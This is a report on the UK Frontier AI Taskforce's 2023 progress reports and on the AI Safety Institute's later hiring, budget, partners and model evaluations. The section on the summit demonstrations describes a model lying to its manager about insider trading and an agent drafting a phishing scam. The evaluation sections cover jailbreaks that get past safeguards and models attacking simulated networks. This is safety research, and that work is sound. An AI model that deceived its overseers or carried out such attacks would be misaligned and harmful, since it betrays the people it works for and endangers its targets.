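# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce's progress reports of 2023 and what the AI Safety Institute delivered

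## What the two reports of 2023 said and promised

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a small research team in the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). From June to November 2023 it studied what the most capable AI models could do and what harm they might cause. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote two progress reports, dated 7 September and 30 October 2023, on its hiring, partner organisations, computing power and access to AI companies' models. In November the government made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

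### Why the government set up the Taskforce

The plan for the Taskforce included safety from the start, but its main theme was growth. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, announced an initial £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on huge volumes of text, images or other data so that people can use it for many different tasks. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, referred to "sovereign" capability, meaning AI skill and infrastructure that the country itself controls. The ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, where they expected the first pilots within six months. Donelan said the Taskforce would put safety and reliability first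 because businesses and the public would not take up a technology they did not trust.

Ministers modelled the new unit on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic and had its chair report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. By the time they appointed Hogarth on 18 June, the emphasis had already begun to shift towards safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said that a key focus for the coming months would be safety research ahead of the first global summit on AI safety, which Sunak was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, and he agreed to sell personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

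On 12 September he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that the core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough technical skill inside government to examine AI models without depending on the companies that make them. He argued that over the previous decade brilliant academics had left universities for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the most advanced work had moved with them. He said the companies had made an earnest attempt to test their own models, but he did not think the country could go on relying on firms "marking their own homework" with such a consequential technology.

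The government calls these models frontier AI, which it defined for the summit as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Its October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples and left out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which works on proteins. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026.

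An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards, the protections a developer adds, prevent harmful use. An evaluator might measure how much a model helps someone planning a cyberattack, or look for signs that it deceives its operators. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology policy paper that launched the Institute, states that an evaluation is not a pass-or-fail test. The results add to what people know about a model, and someone other than the evaluator decides how to respond.

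In pre-deployment testing, outsiders evaluate a model before its developer releases it, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. This depends on model access, meaning what the developer lets testers use and when. The developer may give them the public product, an unreleased version, or the model's internal details. After release, researchers and users often find abilities that the earlier tests missed. As the UK government noted in its discussion paper, people can also make a finished model more capable at little cost, with better prompts or with tools such as a web browser. This is why there is also interest in testing models after release.

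### The report of 7 September

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report eleven weeks after Hogarth took up his post. He began by stating that the Foundation Model Taskforce was now called the Frontier AI Taskforce and that its mission was to build a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI".

Some of the work Hogarth reported was complete. The taskforce had a seven-member advisory board, which included the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. DSIT had employed only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, and by his count the team now had over 50 years of combined experience. He had also signed up a first set of partners, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits.

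The Taskforce had reached agreements with its partners, but the work was still to come. Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce was "kicking off" its collaboration with Trail of Bits and would be working with ARC Evals in the weeks before the summit. The Taskforce was also arranging computing power with the data science team at 10 Downing Street. Hogarth wrote that the leading companies "have already committed to giving us deep model access", but this made access sound more settled than it was, because the companies had only pledged it.

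Hogarth made larger promises about the future. The Taskforce planned to grow its team "by another order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold. He called it a core goal to give its researchers the same resources for safety work as they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. He also said the Taskforce's evaluations would "help set a standard for the world".

Hogarth's promise of a tenfold increase didn't specify the measure. He had just used "order-of-magnitude" to describe the growth in his researchers' combined years of experience, and if he meant the same measure here, he was promising more than 500 years. But he wrote of scaling up the team, which most readers would take to mean people. Five days later he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had 10 people with real frontier expertise, so a tenfold larger team would have about 100. The two readings are very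 different tests of success, since a few senior recruits can add many years of experience without adding many people.

### Whose reports they were

Both reports are labelled "Independent report" on GOV.UK. The page for the second, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), names the Taskforce's own chair as the writer. Under GOV.UK's guidance for its publishers, *Publications*, that label is for reports that the government commissions and non-government organisations write, and the government's own reports belong in another category. Hogarth came from outside government and was unpaid, but the Taskforce was, in its own words, "functionally a part" of DSIT. The department's most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, the department's ministers answered to Parliament, and the Taskforce came under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department. Hogarth cited no outside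 check on his figures.

Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government", and in October he explained the reports by remarking that "effective start-ups send regular updates to investors". Like a founder writing such an update, he chose the measures of progress, reported growth since the last one and asked for help with hiring. The two reports are therefore good evidence of what the Taskforce wanted to become, but their account of what it had achieved needs support from other sources.

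### The report of 30 October

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second progress report two days before the summit. Hogarth wrote that the team had tripled its capacity in seven weeks, to 150 years of experience. Its network had grown to 11 organisations with the addition of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined, which builds open-source tools for AI governance. He also listed the Taskforce's support for Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, as an achievement, although he later described what the machine would be "when built". He promised that the first results of the research programme would appear in demonstrations on the summit's opening day, which was the only promise in either report with a firm date.

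In September he wrote that the companies had "already committed" to giving access to their models, but in October he wrote only that the Taskforce had been working with them since June "to secure" it. At least some of the access was therefore still missing four months after the pledge.

Hogarth also described the September report as firmer than it was. In October he wrote that the Taskforce had said it would hold itself accountable by tracking its researchers' total years of experience, but the September wording was conditional: "If this is our metric for state capacity". The October report does not repeat the promise of another tenfold increase or the hope of a world standard. Hogarth wrote only that the Taskforce was continuing to grow.

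Hogarth also expected that, "on the current course", "a small handful of companies" would finish training models in the first half of 2024 that "could produce another significant jump in capabilities" beyond the best of 2023. This was a forecast of when training would end, and a company may release a model months after that. Hogarth did not name the companies or say how to measure a significant jump, and "could" allowed for models that turned out to be no great advance. If he was right, anyone who wanted to examine those models before the public got them would need staff, tests and access in place within two to eight months.

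Hogarth concluded from this that it was "critical" for someone to assess new models rigorously and independently, both before and after deployment, but he did not say that the Taskforce would do it. Three days later, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers announced that the Institute would test new types of frontier AI before and after release, and that its first task was to have the processes ready before the next year's models launched.

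The table lists the aims from the two reports that later events can confirm or refute.

| Aim | Where Hogarth stated it | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research team larger by "another order of magnitude" | September | Yes, about tenfold, but with no unit | None |
| A network of partner organisations | September and October | 11 reached by 30 October; no target beyond that | None |
| The same resources for safety work as researchers have at leading companies | September; in October for computing power only | None | None |
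| Deep and early access to companies' models | September and October | None | None |
| Independent assessment of new models before and after release | October | None | None, though the forecast pointed to the first half of 2024 |
| Evaluations that help set a standard for the world | September | None | None |

### From Taskforce to Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and on 2 November, the last day of the summit, the Taskforce became the Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair, the advisory board carried over and the research team formed the core of the new body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the Institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to drive basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies and the public. The department also said the Institute would not be a regulator, would not declare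 any system "safe" and would not be responsible for a company's decision to release a model. The Institute would depend on the companies for access to their models. They had pledged that access to the Taskforce, and the department wrote that it would "seek" the same for the Institute.

The Taskforce's remit also extended beyond safety research. As late as 19 September, in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the government told Parliament that Hogarth's researchers and a team of civil servants would together develop safety research, strengthen UK AI capability and deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector. Hogarth's two reports are almost entirely about safety research. Ministers had allowed six months for the first public-service pilots, which ended on 24 October. Hogarth's second report, published six days later, did not mention any pilots.

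On 2 November Donelan wrote to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, to explain the transition. In the letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) described the Institute's safety work at length but did not say what would happen to the other two tasks. According to the department's policy paper, which she attached, the Institute would continue the safety research and evaluations, while finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's capabilities would "remain in DSIT as policy functions". *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported the split for civil servants the next day. All six aims in the table went to the Institute.

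Hogarth had told the peers in September that the work was "a sequencing challenge", with national security risks first and the opportunities later. "If you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing," he said. The later stage would therefore fall to other people. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, about this on 28 November (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He acknowledged that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety since the spring, but disputed that safety and innovation were in conflict, because people would adopt AI only if it was safe. The government was waiting for evidence on a sovereign language model, and each department was to work out its own public-sector uses. He said the Institute would have about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, some £400 million in all, as long as it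 could show that its work added value.

In its report of 2 February 2024, quoted in Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024), the committee backed the government's overall approach but judged that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety". Peers were still debating UK capability in June 2026. On Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* page about global governance, Lord Markham pointed to recent American restrictions on foreigners' access to certain advanced models and asked how the UK would keep its own access reliable. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that it was ensuring "sovereign capability based on our strengths". On Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* page about national security, from the same month, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, was still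 asking for a sovereign UK model.

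## Recruiting staff and partners, 2023 to 2026

Until early 2024, Hogarth reported the growth of his research team mainly in years of experience. The count started at three years, with DSIT's only frontier AI researcher. Hogarth named him in the Frontier AI Taskforce's September report as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April 2023 to join the department.

### The years-of-experience measure

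Hogarth published four totals. The last is in *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), the third progress report and the first published after the Taskforce became the Institute.

| Date | Total years | Growth since the previous total | Years gained per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | – | – |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | About 17-fold in 11 weeks | About 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Threefold in seven and a half weeks | About 13 |
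| January 2024 | 168 | 12% in about three months | About 1.4 |

The 17-fold rise of the first summer was due in large part to the low starting point, since ten recruits with five years' experience each would have produced it. After the summit, growth almost stopped. Hogarth wrote that the Institute had spent those months consolidating the team around its core research, and two of the researchers he had announced in 2023 had left.

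Another tenfold rise would have taken the team to 500 years of combined experience. By January 2024 it had a third of that. At that winter's pace of 18 years a quarter, gaining the rest would have taken more than four and a half years.

In the same report, Hogarth said that the Institute had 23 technical researchers. If all 168 years of experience belonged to them, they averaged about 7 years each. In September the average had been about 5, if the 50 years belonged to the ten people with real frontier expertise whom he described to the Lords. On these assumptions, the average rose, probably because the later recruits were more senior.

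The total is hard to interpret for other reasons too. None of the three reports defines a year of frontier AI experience, so it is unclear whether a year of a doctorate counted the same as a year of training models at OpenAI. It is also unclear how Hogarth counted part-time people. Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's first research director, for example, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. The total can also rise when nobody joins, because 23 people who stay for three months gain almost six years of experience between them, which would be about a third of the rise that winter.

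Experience is also not a very good measure of ability. In May 2026 Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate, led the Institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He would have added very little to Hogarth's total years of experience.

In February 2024 Hogarth still called the combined years "our core KPI", or key performance indicator. Three months later, the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) omitted this total and gave the number of technical researchers as "over 30".

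### From 23 researchers to more than 100

The change to headcount made the Institute's growth easier to check, because in February Hogarth had also set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. The Institute grew from 23 to just over 30 by late May, adding about two a month. At that rate it would have finished the year with about 45, so it had to hire faster to meet the target. Also in May, it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there.

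It is uncertain whether the Institute had 50 researchers by that December, but it passed the target within the next year or so. DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that the Institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. The AI Security Institute gave the same figure on its website and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times put the whole workforce at "roughly 100 employees", which is hard to reconcile with the official figures. The newspaper may have mistaken the number of technical staff for the total.

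If Hogarth was promising ten times as many people, the Institute kept the promise in under three years, growing from ten frontier experts to more than 100 technical staff. That comparison is a little generous, because "technical staff" may include engineers he would not have counted as frontier experts in 2023. If he meant years of experience, 100 staff would need to average five years each to reach 500. The average was higher than that in early 2024, but it may have fallen since, because a team that has grown this fast may have hired many younger people.

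### Hiring and pay

In October 2023 Hogarth said the Frontier AI Taskforce's hardest challenge so far had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Taskforce's second report.

The government could at least hire faster. Civil service posts normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, whereas AI companies often take about a week from application to first day. In 2024 the Institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the Commission's response. The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission piloted "class approvals", which let the Institute hire a small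 number of people outside open competition if the roles were of an agreed type and the candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored how the Institute used these approvals and later raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

The Civil Service Commission was praising its own pilot and did not say how many people were hired this way. The timing fits, though, since the Institute roughly tripled its technical staff between May 2024 and 2026. One drawback is that the exemption brings in specialists for a fixed period, so the Institute, which is meant to be permanent, has to keep replacing or re-engaging them.

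Pay is still well below what AI companies offer. Most of the Institute's offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills, and the employer adds almost 29% of base salary in pension contributions. The New York Times reported that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty" in government. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement for the head of the organisation, offered £100,000 to £162,500, a maximum only 12% above the top of the range for technical staff.

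In their November 2026 opinion article, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged that the Institute had brought top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. They called the technical staff the Institute's most critical asset and warned against overstretching them.

### The budget

The Taskforce started with £100 million. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year, close to what Viscount Camrose had told peers to expect. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. The Institute had almost nine times as much at the exchange rate the newspaper used.

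DSIT set aside £240 million in its research and development budget for the Institute for the four years from April 2026. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than before, even though the Institute had just grown quickly. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the Institute to test new AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards. If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year.

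The two sums add up to £360 million, the same figure The New York Times gave in May for the government's total backing. The match must be a coincidence, because the article appeared five months before the Treasury announced the extra money.

### Who stayed and who left

The researchers Hogarth named in 2023 had mixed careers at the Institute. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, came to help plan the research programme before the summit and returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was one of two recruits named at the top of the October report. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that she and the Institute had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue her other projects. He also wrote that he had announced her as a research director, but in October he had said only that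 she would be "working with the Taskforce" on safety infrastructure and the effects of AI on society. Some of the 150 years of experience reported that autumn may therefore have belonged to people who never held permanent posts.

The February recruits stayed longer. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was best known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people supervise systems more capable than they are. Hogarth said a potential recruit had told him in July 2023 that the Taskforce might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed both, Irving as chief scientist and Summerfield as research director.

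Jade Leung, the other leading recruit of October 2023, rose furthest. She had led work at OpenAI on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks). She became the Institute's chief technology officer by May 2024 and later also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She stayed at the Institute as vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

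The directors changed as well. Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who ran the Taskforce in 2023, took charge of a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet in August 2026 (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). This body is separate from Hogarth's. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, was the Institute's interim director in the first half of 2026. By 30 November the Institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

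Hogarth was still chair in May 2026. The holdings he gave up for the job included an early stake in Anthropic. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was heading for $900 billion. He told The New York Times that selling had been an "expensive" choice but the right one.

### The advisory board and Matt Clifford

In September 2023, the advisory board had three members from national security: Anne Keast-Butler of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser Matt Collins, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, represented people who would use AI in public services. The AI researchers were Yoshua Bengio, who was still on the board in mid-2026, and Paul Christiano. Christiano had close ties to one of the Taskforce's partners, ARC Evals, which was then part of the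 Alignment Research Center he had co-founded. Hogarth stated in the Taskforce's first report that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest.

The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also Sunak's joint representative for the summit and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. Anthropic's appointment of Clifford as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. The role covers the company's dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep his post at ARIA.

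Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI, and she called the combination "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal. Her complaint was about ARIA, and she did not mention Clifford's work for the Taskforce.

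Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September, saying he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that The Guardian had instead reported that pressure from senior MPs forced him out. Onwurah was not satisfied and said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

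The government replied on 18 September. McDonald (2026), the science minister, wrote that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was not to take part in decisions that could benefit the company or use ARIA's information to help it. He would remain as chair until 6 November under stricter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. McDonald said he was confident in these measures but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's process. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to manage in this way.

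### The partner organisations

Hogarth also used outside organisations for expertise the small team lacked. The table lists the 11 partners as of October 2023 and the work he described for them in his two reports that year.

| Partner | Field | Work described in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Tests for catastrophic risks | Assess risks just beyond the current frontier before the summit |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research | Support the work with ARC Evals |
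| RAND | Public policy research | Support the work with ARC Evals |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity | Study the risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Public participation in governing technology | Develop social evaluations, with both co-founders on secondment |
| Center for AI Safety | Research on large-scale AI risks | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists |
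| Apollo Research | Deceptive behaviour in models | Study how people might lose control of AI systems |
| OpenMined | Open-source tools for AI governance | Build infrastructure for safety research across governments and research organisations |
| Advai | Testing of AI systems | None |
| Faculty | Applied AI | None |
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity | None |

The word "partner" covered different relationships. In September Hogarth wrote only that the Taskforce would be "engaging with" Redwood Research and RAND, but in October he counted both as partners. The Collective Intelligence Project, by contrast, was lending the Taskforce its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang.

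In the Frontier AI Taskforce's October report, Hogarth cited recent publications by his researchers and partners as evidence of their quality. One, from the Collective Intelligence Project, was about letting the public help write a "constitution", a set of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Another was about language models that learn a fact in one direction and cannot apply it in reverse. He listed these papers only seven weeks after announcing the first partnerships and did not say that the Taskforce had commissioned them, so they are weak evidence of what the partnerships produced. He described work in progress by Trail of Bits, Apollo Research and OpenMined, but no finished product. The partners also helped prepare the research that the Taskforce demonstrated at the summit.

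By February 2024 the network had grown to over 20 organisations. Hogarth named three of the newcomers, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, and gave them the job of helping to build the Institute's set of evaluations, which was more specific than the jobs most of the original partners had. He wanted the Institute to be a hub for safety work in companies and universities. By 2026 it was also supporting outside researchers directly, with more than £15 million in grants.

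Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that a sector has since grown up around the Institute and the Bletchley summit. They name Apollo Research and Faculty among its firms and say it provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The Institute can take only part of the credit, since both firms were working with the Taskforce before the summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the Institute to help British companies become trusted providers of AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for customers and governments. The Institute would help set the requirements for sensitive uses, and the UK's national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen the Institute's remit, which is limited to security research.

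## Tests, tools and computing power, 2023 to 2026

As promised, the Taskforce showed its first research results on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the Bletchley summit, in a series of demonstrations. Over the next three years the Institute (AISI) built a regular programme of tests on the same themes.

### The summit demonstrations

Hogarth planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's October report, he predicted they would be "the most compelling and nuanced presentations" of these risks by any government so far.

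Partner organisations supplied the experiments on loss of control described in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). METR, formerly ARC Evals, told an AI agent (a model that can plan and use tools such as a web browser) to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. In one attempt the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a scam email, but got stuck setting up an email account and a fake university website.

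Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio. The researchers told it that insider trading was illegal, sent it messages about looming bankruptcy and then gave it an insider tip. The model bought the shares 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about what it had known. Redwood Research had a capable model write code with deliberate security flaws and asked a weaker model to find them, but the weaker model missed them about half the time.

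To study societal harm, the researchers asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and History, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. It usually suggested that the less affluent teenager become a historian instead.

AISI described research on misuse from before the summit but did not say how much of it the delegates saw. With Trail of Bits, the team found a limited number of hacking tasks in which a model might help a novice, based on experts' judgement rather than a trial with novices. With Faculty, it used basic prompts to get past one model's safeguards immediately. The team also found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI gave no details of what it showed at the session on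 unpredictable progress, where that result would have been relevant.

AISI acknowledged that the demonstrations were meant to inform a broad audience and were not "robust evaluations research". Apollo's experiment, for example, used a single invented scenario, so the 70% does not show how often models would behave this way at work.

### The first published results

AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024. In April it had tested five large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. AISI (2024) called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and identified their developers only as "major labs".

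| Domain | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Over 600 private questions written by experts | Models answered at a similar level to people with PhD-level training |
| Cybersecurity | Challenges for high-school and university students | Several models solved simple high-school challenges but struggled with university ones |
| Agents | Tasks that need a series of actions | Two models completed short tasks, such as simple software problems, but could not carry out more complex ones |
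| Safeguards | Attempts to obtain harmful answers | All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards |

The human experts had web access and up to an hour for the science questions, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Three of the five models did about as well as the experts and one did slightly worse. The fifth gave many incomplete or partly correct answers.

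Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders did not know which five models AISI had tested or whether they were the latest versions. But Hogarth said in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report that all five were publicly available. The results therefore gave the public a useful picture of the field that spring, but customers could not use them to choose a safer product.

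### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts from a threat, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's computers. The testers turn the threat into tasks that require the same skills, for example finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it. AISI grades each cyber task by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used a set of 70 tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts.

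The model then attempts the task in a self-contained environment. A "scaffold", a layer of software around the model, lets it use tools and keep working over many steps. AISI limits the number of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) the model can process, and repeats each task because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The score is the share of successful attempts.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brought together two years of research on more than 30 models. The models attempted most tasks ten times. The best models succeeded at less than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in the third quarter of 2025.

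An average of 50% could mean that a model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never the rest. The meaning of "apprentice" also varies, from less than a year's experience in the Trends Report to roughly one to three years in AISI's July 2026 definition.

AISI compares the models with human experts in chemistry and biology. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions, and the best models in 2025 scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On advice for fixing failed experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

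### Longer tasks and harder networks

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would take to do them. It timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

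In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the revised rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

By then the test was close to its limit. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a lasting acceleration, but outside research supports the general pace. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

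AISI also builds harder tests called "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with its ranges. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and a newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten attempts.

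AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

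GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with good defences would be a harder target, and the public version of the model would be less likely to attack it.

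### Open-weight models and safeguards

Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. AISI therefore tracks how long these models take to match the best closed ones. In July 2026 it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

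This gap is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards. It may widen again, because the closed models in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI did not assume that open models would repeat that jump as quickly.

Closed models have become harder to misuse, at least in biology. AISI tested two models released six months apart for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. Still, by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also found that protection was often much weaker against requests unrelated to biological weapons.

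### The warnings and forecast of 2023

In September 2023 Hogarth warned that AI approaching "human ability" at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that AI better at "modelling biology" could increase biological threats. In October he changed "human" to "expert" and "modelling" to "advancing", which set a higher threshold.

The cyber warning has held up well. In three years, models went from rarely completing apprentice tasks to attacking whole simulated networks. In December 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. However, AISI's tests measure ability and cannot show how many real attacks have succeeded because of AI.

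The evidence on biology is less complete. Models have clearly become better at biology, as Hogarth expected, but it is less certain how much they would help someone build a weapon. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory than people who used only the internet. AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more succeeded more often. But this may be partly because more determined or capable novices asked more questions, and AISI had not yet published most of this work.

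The table lists the Trends Report milestones relevant to Hogarth's forecast about models that would finish training in the first half of 2024.

| Period | Biology and chemistry | Cyber and software |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Models below the biology PhD baseline | Under 9% on apprentice cyber tasks; under 5% on software tasks of an hour or more |
| Early 2024 | First models above the biology PhD baseline | Just over 10% on apprentice cyber tasks |
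| Mid-2024 | First model above experts at fixing experiments; chemistry PhD baseline passed in the third quarter | No comparable milestone |
| Late 2024 | First workable laboratory plans | Above 20% on apprentice cyber tasks |
| Mid-2025 | First model above experts at fixing experiments from images | First expert-level cyber task; 42% on software tasks of an hour or more |

The forecast was about right for biology but too early for cyber. The biology match is uncertain, because a model released in early 2024 may have finished training in 2023. The big cyber gains came after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering.

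### What the tests can prove

The main objection to using evaluations as evidence of safety is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot easily show that it lacks one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, argued in 2024 that evaluations alone could not establish that an AI product was safe.

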